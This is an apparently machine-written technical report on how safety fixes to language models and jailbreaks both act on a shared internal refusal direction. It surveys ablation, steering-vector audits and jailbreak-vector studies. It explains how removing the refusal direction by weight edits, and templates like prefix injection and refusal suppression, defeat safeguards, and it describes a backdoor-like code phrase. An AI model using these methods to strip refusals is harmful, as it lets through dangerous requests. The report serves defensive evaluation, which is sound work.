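# When safety fixes and adversarial attacks rely on the same internal feature

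## How a fix and an attack can depend on the same internal feature

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually modify a model after its initial training. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, then adjust it again because it also refuses harmless ones. They may also make it follow a data format or try to make it forget something. In this report, a fix is any such deliberate change.

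Shared dependence means that a fix and an attack both work by changing the same internal feature of the model. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop refusing innocent questions may weaken the signal that makes it refuse at all, which is also what attackers try to do. The fixed model can then pass ordinary tests because it still refuses openly harmful requests, but give in to attacks that the original model withstood.

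### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token, usually thousands of them. That list is the token's activation. A layer does not replace the list but reads it and adds to it, and the running total is the residual stream. With x for one token's activation on its way into a layer, the two steps are

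x̃ = x + Attn(x and the activations of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the activation, so anyone with access to the running model can add a vector too, and the later layers will process the sum like any other activation.

A list of n numbers is also a point in a space of n dimensions. There is good evidence that many properties of a text, such as its sentiment or topic, vary along particular directions in that space. The dot product w·h measures how strongly an activation h expresses the property associated with a direction w. It is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries.

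### The fixes

Steering makes the most direct use of this. The developer adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and the number α sets how hard to push and in which direction. The model's weights (its learned parameters) don't change. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to compute v. It uses pairs of multiple-choice prompts that are identical except for the last letter. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows some trait, and the other ends with the letter of the answer that lacks it. Subtracting the second prompt's activation from the first's, then averaging over all the pairs, gives a vector that points towards the trait.

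Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as data that gave the model a hazardous skill. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It matters most for what follows because attackers try to defeat the refusals it produces.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, explains that refusal training is brittle because the model learns to judge the apparent intent of a request, which a user can hide. In the paper's example, a user asks what current, battery and wiring are needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound at a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the question read like a dry specification, but refused when a slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same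 information. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completions", a training method that multiplies an output's helpfulness by its safety to calculate the reward, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. The experiments described below on how refusal works inside a model all used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and it is unclear how far their findings apply to a system trained like GPT-5.

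Refusal training also makes models refuse some harmless requests, often because they sound dangerous. This is called over-refusal. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play and gets a refusal. Over-refusal makes a model annoying to use, so developers have a good reason to apply a further fix against it.

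### Attacks and attackers

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The usual measure of how well it works is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

An attack's measured success rate is less reliable than it looks. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the "attack" was sending unchanged requests several times. Its measured success rate was 100% when answers were checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that are not comparable. Someone checking a fix can avoid much of this trouble by using the same requests, number of attempts and judge before and after the fix.

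The attacker's level of access also matters. A prompt-only attacker can send text to the model and read its replies. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, and so can read and change its activations. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, draws a similar line between black-box and white-box attacks, but its white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data. The weights alone are enough for everything described below. An open-weight model is exposed to white-box attackers as soon as it is released, while a model served only through a company's own website mostly faces prompt-only attackers unless its weights leak.

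### The refusal direction

The idea that fixes and attacks might meet in a single feature comes largely from one experiment. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether a chat model's refusals depend on one direction in its residual stream. They took 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to begin its answer. The refusal direction is the difference in means:

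r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Each layer and token position yields a candidate for r. The researchers kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts, meaning that removing it stopped refusal and adding it caused refusal, with little change to anything else.

To remove a direction they used directional ablation. Scale r to length 1, then replace every activation x with

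x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r, and the subtraction removes that much. With r = (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token so that the model could not represent the direction anywhere.

The researchers tested the effect on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction r made the models refuse less often and write unsafe answers. The researchers then added r at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the models began to refuse those. For example, Gemma 7B refused to give three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

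A white-box attacker can make the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no layer writes along r. This costs under five dollars of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. On 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, the edit raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. The rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 0% to only 22.6% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text), but reached 79.9% without the prompt, which a white-box attacker can leave out. The edit hardly changed scores on general knowledge and school mathematics, although accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by between 1 and 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

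A smaller experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to whether a fix and an attack depend on the same feature. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually unreadable, that an attacker appends to a harmful request to defeat refusal. On Qwen 1.8B, harmful instructions normally produced activations that pointed strongly along the refusal direction. Adding the suffix made the activations look much like those for harmless instructions, while a random suffix of the same length left them pointing strongly along the refusal direction. The attack therefore used text alone to suppress the same quantity that a white-box attacker removes directly. The experiment covered only one model and one suffix, and earlier work cited in the paper had found that such suffixes had little effect on a model's representation of harmfulness.

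The main result has held up. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), removing the average refusal direction raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 10.5% to 41.5%, and amplifying it reduced a success rate of 98% to 5%. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several independent directions that control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, though steering along any of them changed refusal rates in much the same way. It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and allow that it may represent something closer to "harm" or "danger".

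### The safety margin

A little arithmetic shows how a developer's fix and a stranger's jailbreak can add up. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, suggest thinking of refusal as a threshold on a score. The model's activation h on a request gives a harmfulness score w·h, and the model refuses when the score is above some level. The safety margin of a harmful request is the distance between its score and that level. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the new score is

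w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

The extra term α(w·v) does not depend on the request. If it is negative, every harmful request loses the same amount of margin.

Take an invented model that refuses whenever the score is above 0, and a fix that lowers all scores by 3.

| Request | Score before | Response before | Score after | Response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but alarming | 1 | Refuses | −2 | Answers |
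| Plain harmful | 5 | Refuses | 2 | Refuses |
| Disguised harmful | 2 | Refuses | −1 | Answers |

The fix stops the over-refusal, and the model passes the obvious safety test because it still refuses the plain harmful request. A developer who runs only that test will release a model that answers the disguised request, which the original model refused. If the disguised request is the plain one in different words, the rewording lowered the score by 3 points and the fix lowered it by another 3. Neither change alone would have been enough to make the model answer.

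A smaller shift would have worked better here. Lowering the scores by 1.5 puts the alarming but harmless request at −0.5 and the disguised one at 0.5, so the model answers the first and refuses the second. But this works only because the disguised request scored higher than the harmless one. If an attacker finds a disguise that scores 0.8, the original model still refuses it, but every uniform shift large enough to fix the over-refusal will let it through. A steering vector with w·v = 0 would leave all the margins unchanged, so it wouldn't fix the over-refusal either. Fixes for over-refusal are vulnerable to this problem because the behaviour to change and the behaviour to protect depend on the same score, which need not be true of a fix for, say, spelling.

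Real models are more complicated than this. Xiong and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy at many layers, so something like the score exists and is easy to read. They suggest that the model refuses by comparing such a score with a threshold, but this is their interpretation. Later layers also transform the activations in non-linear ways, and a vector that does not change the score at one layer may change it at another.

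### Three forms of shared dependence

In the invented example, the fix pushes against the safety feature. Goyal and Daumé found this pattern in practice with five methods of steering against over-refusal, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models largely kept refusing plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks worked substantially more often. Li and colleagues measured similar harm from vectors for unrelated traits, so the fix doesn't have to target refusal. A fix of this kind mainly helps prompt-only attackers, because they cannot change the activations directly and the developer has done part of that work for them. A white-box attacker gains much less because they can ablate the refusal direction whether or not the fix has weakened it.

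A fix can make the safety feature easier to locate and remove, even while strengthening it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied a defence that disturbs a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. In Llama 2 7B, the training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal out over many. This let them extract a more effective vector for ablation, which helps a white-box attacker. Someone who can only type prompts can't compute or subtract that vector, and may well find the model harder to break than before.

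A fix can also create an input that attackers can supply. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model to drop its caution whenever a prompt contains a code phrase, for the convenience of in-house testers. The phrase would then suppress refusal for anyone who types it. Security researchers call the malicious version a backdoor or trojan, which NIST describes as a hidden modification that changes a model's function when an attacker gives the signal, but the effect doesn't require malice. An attacker who can only send prompts needs nothing more than to learn or guess the phrase, which makes this form especially bad for a model behind an interface. A white-box attacker has other methods of attack, though having the weights may help in searching for the phrase.

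A successful attack on a fixed model does not by itself show that the fix did damage. In NIST's *attack surface* entry, part of its glossary of security terms, the attack surface is the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. A fix may enlarge that surface, or it may merely fail to shrink it. Goyal and Daumé separate the two by reporting every measure as a change,

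Δ = m(M') − m(M)

where M is the original model, M' is the fixed one and m is the measure, such as the attack success rate. If a jailbreak works on 30% of harmful requests before the fix and 30% after, the fix has failed to shrink the attack surface. That is a serious shortcoming in a defence and no objection at all to a change of output format. If the rate goes from 30% to 55%, the fix has enlarged the surface, and the developer has a problem whatever the purpose was. A rate of 55% on the fixed model alone would fit either story.

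Abbas and colleagues attacked each model with a refusal vector computed from its own activations. Under this attack, the model with latent adversarial training still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, and the original model refused 20.4%. They describe the defended model as more vulnerable, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the safer reading is that the defence did not help against this attack and may have made the model slightly more vulnerable.

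## Finding the internal features that attacks change

To tell whether a fix and an attack depend on the same feature, a developer first needs a list of the features that attacks change in the model. The refusal direction belongs on the list, but it is probably not the only entry. Some jailbreaks weaken a separate signal for how harmful a request is. Refusal itself may have several directions, and models that reason before answering seem to make part of the refusal decision later.

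### What jailbreaks do to activations

The basic measurement compares the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak. The average difference over many requests is a jailbreak vector:

v_j = average of (activation with jailbreak j − activation without it)

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 25 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and measured these differences in four open-weight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They read the activations in a middle layer at the end of the instruction. Each kind of jailbreak formed its own cluster, even the unreadable suffixes, which differ from one request to the next. In the two Vicuna models, related kinds also lay near each other: jailbreaks that dictate the style of the answer, those that assign an evil persona, and those that use fiction. This grouping was less clear in Qwen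 14B and MPT 7B. The clusters are also weak evidence about mechanism, because two jailbreaks that look quite different can still defeat refusal in the same way.

A later version of the paper tested that possibility. Ball and colleagues (2026) found that the jailbreak vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in the same four models. They then reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting a jailbreak vector, often one from a different kind of attack. The table gives the average share of these jailbreaks that still worked.

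| Model | After subtracting a random vector | After subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting a jailbreak vector without its harmfulness component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |

The harmfulness component in the last column comes from a harmfulness direction, the average difference between activations on harmful questions and on harmless rewrites of them. Removing this component made the vectors much less effective in three of the four models. Ball and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks mostly work by lowering what they call the model's perception of harmfulness. But what remained of the vectors still worked better than a random vector in every model, so either the jailbreaks share something else too or the direction captured only part of the harmfulness signal.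 Subtracting jailbreak vectors gave a near-perfect result for Qwen, but it also lowered that model's score on a general-knowledge test by 16 percentage points.

Several cases do not fit. In MPT 7B, the harmfulness component made almost no difference, and jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness score much less than in other models. The size of the drop is also a poor guide to how dangerous a jailbreak is. In Qwen 14B, a persona jailbreak called "evil confidant" worked on 96% of requests while lowering the score comparatively little. Jailbreaks that asked for a poem lowered it more than almost any other kind, yet worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B.

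Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, started from the refusal direction instead. They tested three models with four attacks: optimised suffixes, rewrites by a second language model, prompts from a genetic algorithm, and templates written by people. For the prompts that succeeded, they compared the average shift in activations with the refusal direction. All four attacks moved activations in the opposite direction to refusal, far more than chance would predict, in every layer except the earliest.

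They then restored the refusal feature during the attack. With r̂ for the refusal direction at length 1, they replaced each activation h with

h' = h − r̂(r̂·h) + m

where m is the average component along r̂ for the same harmful requests without the attack. This disabled nearly all the attacks. However, Arditi and colleagues had already made models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, so raising it to its "harmful" level might produce a refusal whatever route the attack had taken. The direction of the shifts is better evidence that attacks weaken the feature.

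### Harmfulness and refusal

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two sets could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. Neither Ball and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues could fully distinguish these possibilities.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that chat models answered and harmless ones that they refused. Chat models wrap a user's text in a template, which puts a few formatting tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but by the last token of the whole prompt they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Leaving out the formatting tokens made models refuse much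 less, which suggests that part of the refusal forms at those tokens.

A second test followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether the instruction could cause harm, and the model could answer only "Certainly" or "No". When Zhao and colleagues steered along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A commenter on their post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" answers the question, so the refusal direction had not produced a true refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may only elicit refusal words, and that it is unclear whether models represent declining as anything more than that. Their case for a separate harmfulness direction does not depend on resolving this question.

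The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters because attacks differ in which signal they weaken. *HARC* (2026) compared three jailbreaks after the model had read the prompt but before it began to answer. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed refusal and left harmfulness intact. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, pushed harmfulness below zero while the refusal signal stayed active. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both. The PAIR result seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR moved activations against the refusal feature. But their feature was the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests at a single position, so a fall in harmfulness could have looked like a fall in refusal.

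A developer who measures only the harmfulness signal or only the refusal signal can miss serious damage. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal, so a check on that signal alone would not detect that the model had stopped refusing. Measuring only refusal could miss a fix that lowers the harmfulness signal, which is part of what an attack like PAIR does, but leaves the refusal direction unchanged.

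A strong harmfulness signal does not guarantee a refusal either. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack on Qwen2.5 1.5B that supplies the opening of the model's answer. The attack defeated refusal, but a monitor that read the harmfulness signal still caught every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms. Adding the harmfulness direction restored refusal on 71–83% of harmful requests at the best settings, but it also made the model refuse 40–50% of harmless ones.

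### One refusal direction or several

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crime. Others were unrelated to harm and covered requests that lacked necessary information, asked for something the model cannot do, or treated the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular.

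Ablating the safety direction removed most safety refusals. Models still refused at a rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the non-safety categories, so some other component must support those refusals. The researchers also built a mixed direction from prompts in all 11 categories. On a test pool that combined the categories, ablating this direction made Qwen 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B stop refusing 87%, 70% and 81% of the harmful prompts they had refused before. Ablating the safety direction had this effect on only 13%, 14% and 2% of them. These low figures are hard to reconcile with the large drop in safety refusals in the other test, but they are a good reason not to rely on a direction from a single dataset.

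Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features, to see why steering along any of these directions has much the same effect. They found a core of features common to all categories and a larger set that affected only certain topics or styles of refusal. The 11 directions are therefore different mixtures of overlapping features. This is why a fix for a seemingly unrelated kind of refusal, such as asking for missing details too often, could also weaken safety refusals.

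Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a sharper separation in the same Gemma model. The directions for harmful content and for questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, had a cosine similarity of only 0.25. Ablating features tied to harmful content cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating features tied to questions about the model cut refusal of those questions to 35% and lowered refusal of harmful requests only to 95%. The evidence is thin because they fitted each direction to only 10 prompts per category and tested the ablations on 10 to 20.

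Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until removing it stopped refusal and adding it caused refusal, with little effect on ordinary answers. They then looked for a concept cone, a region in which every direction controls refusal. With perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N as its edges, the cone contains every direction

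r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

Researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

Perpendicular directions need not be independent. Ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. The researchers therefore set a stricter condition, which required that ablating either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the ordinary refusal direction.

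Attackers who control only the prompt can suppress at least one of these extra directions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress a direction independent of the ordinary one, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This doesn't show that common jailbreaks suppress the same direction. Their search for new directions also used example refusals and harmful answers from models steered with the ordinary refusal direction, which may have limited how different the new directions could be.

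Most of this dispute is about what to count. A model can have many directions that change refusal when manipulated, a smaller number that existing jailbreaks use, and one overall tendency to refuse that all these directions raise or lower. The directions that jailbreaks use matter most for checking a fix, and the broad mixed direction is a reasonable first approximation to them.

### Reasoning models and other languages

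A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or working text, before its answer, so whether it refuses can be determined after the prompt ends. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They generated several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers for each chain. Answers varied much less once the chain was fixed, so whether the model refuses must be partly determined while it writes the chain. In a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model refused on prompts where the outcome varied. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

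The researchers then computed one refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. The two generally had low cosine similarity. On 24 prompts that every model had refused, they scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full, specific compliance). Ablating the chain-of-thought direction raised the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 0.89, while ablating the prompt-end direction raised it to only 0.29. In the other three models, ablating the prompt-end direction had a somewhat larger effect, so neither position is reliably better.

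Ablation was less reliable than in ordinary chat models and did more damage, typically reducing scores on difficult reasoning tests by 5–30% in relative terms. When the prompt-end direction was ablated, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish its chain of thought in 40% of attempts. A linear change can still affect refusal in these models, but a checker cannot assume that one direction captures most of it.

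A refusal direction found in one language largely carries over to others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English. Removing the English refusal direction made models far more willing to answer harmful requests in every language. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai was almost as widely effective, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases.

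Yoruba was the exception because the models had little refusal to remove. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of harmful Yoruba requests, compared with 2% in English. The English direction still had some effect in Gemma 2 9B, where ablating it raised Yoruba compliance from 57% to 87%.

The models also separated harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside English. On a scale where higher values mean tighter, better-separated clusters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. The safety margin can therefore differ between languages even when they share the same direction. A developer can compute the direction in English, but should measure how strongly harmful requests activate it in every language the product supports.

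### Choosing how to measure a feature

The middle layers are the best place to begin. Ball and colleagues found that jailbreak vectors from early and late layers of Qwen 14B stopped far fewer attacks than those from middle layers. In Gemma 2 9B, Khindkar and Povarova found that ablating harmful-content features at layer 9 had almost no effect. Adding directions at layer 25 or later garbled the output at lower strengths than adding them at layer 20. The best layer can depend on the purpose. For Llama 3 8B, Joad and colleagues used layer 12 for ablation and layer 16 for steering. Testing every layer is therefore safer than copying a number from a paper. If ablation leaves refusals intact, the direction or layer is wrong. If ablation makes the model incoherent, a drop in refusals is not evidence that it removed the refusal mechanism, so Wang and colleagues rejected candidates that changed first-word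 probabilities too much on harmless prompts.

**Token position.** The natural place to measure harmfulness is the last token of the instruction, and for refusal it is the formatting tokens that follow. But a direction measured at a single token may mostly reflect which token it is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found this problem with a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs and stopped using that direction as a comparison. For example, if the harmful prompts mostly end in question marks and the harmless ones in full stops, the direction could separate the two sets perfectly and still be useless for detecting harm. Giving both sets the same endings exposes the error, because the separation then disappears.

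**Contrast data.** The easiest approach is to compare harmful requests with everyday instructions, as Yu and colleagues did with 500 of each, but such lists also differ in topic and wording. Using harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, as Ball and colleagues did, removes much of that difference. To find a refusal direction, it is better still to compare requests that the model refused with similar ones that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered can then be used to test a direction. A refusal direction should score them by whether the model refused, and a harmfulness direction by whether the request was harmful.

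Small samples can be misleading. Khindkar and Povarova note that with ten prompts per category and 3,584 dimensions, any linear classifier separates the groups perfectly. Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts per group and recomputed the direction from new prompts where they had enough data. If the two directions differ noticeably, the sample is too small or too mixed.

A single direction is easy to compute and interpret, and the mixed direction covers a wide range of refusals. Using several directions is worth the extra effort when substantial refusal remains after ablating one, or when a jailbreak succeeds without lowering the refusal score. Joad and colleagues warn that models with 70 billion parameters or more may have richer or more redundant internal mechanisms than the 7–9 billion parameter models they studied.

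### The minimum set

For a chat model, a developer needs at least the first three of these features. A reasoning model needs all four.

| Feature | How to compute it | Test before use |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed refusal direction | Refused minus answered requests from many categories, at the end of the prompt | Ablating it stops most refusals, and adding it causes refusals |
| Harmfulness direction | Harmful requests minus harmless rewrites with the same endings, at the last token of the instruction | Harmful requests score high even when the model answers them |
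| Jailbreak vectors | The same harmful requests with and without each jailbreak, using only successful attempts | Subtracting them stops far more attacks than subtracting a random vector |
| Chain-of-thought refusal direction | Refused minus answered requests, averaged over the chain of thought | Ablating it reduces refusal without leaving the reasoning unfinished |

Where possible, the developer should compute jailbreak vectors for at least three attacks: one that mainly lowers refusal, one that mainly lowers harmfulness and one that lowers both. If a jailbreak works without shifting activations along either direction, its vector is the only record of what it changed, and the developer should also search for an independent refusal direction. The developer should extract all of these vectors from the original model, before applying the fix, so that the fix cannot alter the features it will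 be compared with.

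## Measuring a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction

The easiest check on a steering vector used as a fix is to measure how far it points along the refusal direction. This takes one line of arithmetic and no generated text, so a developer can run it on every candidate vector before testing any on prompts. The result predicts quite well which vectors will make jailbreaks easier in most of the models studied so far, but it is much less useful for working out how to repair those vectors.

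### Computing the overlap

The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(v, r) = (v·r) / (|v| |r|)

Here v is the steering vector, r is the refusal direction, and |v| is the length of v, which is the square root of v·v. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Take v = (−3, 4, 0) and r = (1, 0, 0). The dot product is −3 and the lengths are 5 and 1, so the cosine is −0.6. Adding v therefore pushes activations away from refusal. To remove the overlap, the developer applies directional ablation to the steering vector instead of to the model's activations:

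v' = v − r(r·v) = (−3, 4, 0) + 3(1, 0, 0) = (0, 4, 0)

The new vector has a cosine of 0 with r and keeps everything in v that was perpendicular to it.

The cosine ignores length. Steering with strength α moves every activation along r by α(v·r). In this example, that shift is −3 when α is 1 and −6 when α is 2, although the cosine is −0.6 both times. It makes sense to record the shift as well and compare it with the average gap between harmful and harmless requests along r, which is the length of r before it is scaled to unit length.

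The sign of α matters too. A vector with a positive cosine with r strengthens refusal when added and weakens it when subtracted. If the developer compares v with a jailbreak vector instead of r, a positive cosine means that adding v is dangerous, because it partly reproduces the jailbreak's effect.

### How much overlap arises by chance

Two random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d in d dimensions. In three dimensions the standard deviation is 0.58, so the −0.6 in the example would be unremarkable. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it is about 0.016, and chance would essentially never produce −0.6. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that at this size, a cosine beyond 0.05 in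 either direction is more than three standard deviations from zero. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a looser cut-off of two standard deviations, or about 0.03.

Unlike random vectors, real activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone, so even unrelated ones can have a high cosine. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on 20 neutral sentences and got an average cosine of 0.845 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. None of the models in that study gave a negative cosine, even for opposite emotions such as happy and sad. The usual recipes for v and r subtract one average activation from another, which removes much, but perhaps not all, of what activations have in common. A more realistic baseline is to split a set of ordinary prompts in half at random, subtract one half's average activation from the other's,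 and repeat this a few hundred times to see how large the cosines with r become.

A steering vector computed from too few examples is also unreliable. In the cross-modal study, most vectors barely changed when computed from different halves of the data (a cosine of at least 0.91 between the two versions), but for some the cosine was as low as 0.45. A developer who gets a cosine that low needs more data before comparing the vector with any other.

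A cosine outside the chance range shows that the overlap is real. Whether an overlap of that size affects safety is an empirical matter.

### An audit of nine trait vectors

The main evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose audit appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026. They tested six open-weight chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each model, they used pairs of multiple-choice prompts to build nine steering vectors, one for each trait. The traits were sycophancy, openness, hallucination, self-awareness, survival instinct, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), preference for immediate reward, willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They chose traits with no explicit connection to refusal.

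The researchers steered each model at a single layer with strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and gave it 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Each request came in three forms: plain, with prefix injection, and with refusal suppression. Prefix injection tells the model to begin its answer with a given sentence agreeing to the request. Refusal suppression forbids apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot". Both are fixed templates that any attacker can use with access only to the prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible, and the attack success rate excludes incomprehensible answers.

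On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With an attack added, the changes were much larger, and the extremes across the whole audit were an increase of 57 points and a decrease of 50. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen 14B for instructions on counterfeiting money, it refused both with and without steering towards sycophancy. When they added prefix injection, the unsteered model still refused but the steered one complied. Neither the vector nor the attack was enough on its own, as the safety-margin account predicts.

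Their most striking figures also come from Qwen 14B, where the attack success rate was 4% without steering, 42% with steering towards self-awareness, and 80% with both steering and a simple attack. The 42% is hard to reconcile with the modest changes they usually found on plain requests. In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), two of the same researchers steered the same model towards the same trait, and the rate on plain requests rose by only 8 points at the highest strength. They used a different judge, which may explain some of the difference. With refusal suppression added, the same vector raised the rate by 39 points, so in both papers the combination was far more dangerous than steering alone.

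It is hard to predict from a trait's name how steering towards it will affect a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect of a more compliant model. But steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made the models harder to jailbreak. Steering in the opposite direction roughly reversed these effects. Developers are much more likely to subtract a prejudice than to add one, but subtracting the anti-LGBTQ vector would also tend to make a model easier to jailbreak.

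Ordinary capability tests would not reliably have revealed the problem. The researchers also tested three of the vectors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores changed by at most 3.2 points in four of the models, but by up to 8.5 in Llama 7B and 12.3 in Qwen 7B.

### How well the cosine predicts the damage

To find out whether overlap with the refusal direction explained these differences, Li and colleagues first reduced each vector's effect to a single number, the change in attack success rate (ASR) per unit of steering strength:

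ASR slope = (ASR at α = 1.5 − ASR at α = −1.5) / 3

For each model they then fitted a straight line through its vectors:

ASR slope = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

A negative γ₁ means vectors pointing against refusal make attacks more successful. In Qwen 7B under prefix injection, γ₁ was −125, so the line predicts that a vector with a cosine 0.1 lower than another's will add about 12.5 more points to the attack success rate per unit of strength.

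The correlations between cosine and ASR slope were strong in nearly every case:

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −0.82 | 0.15 | −0.94 |
| Llama 7B | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.97 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Qwen 32B | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.96 |

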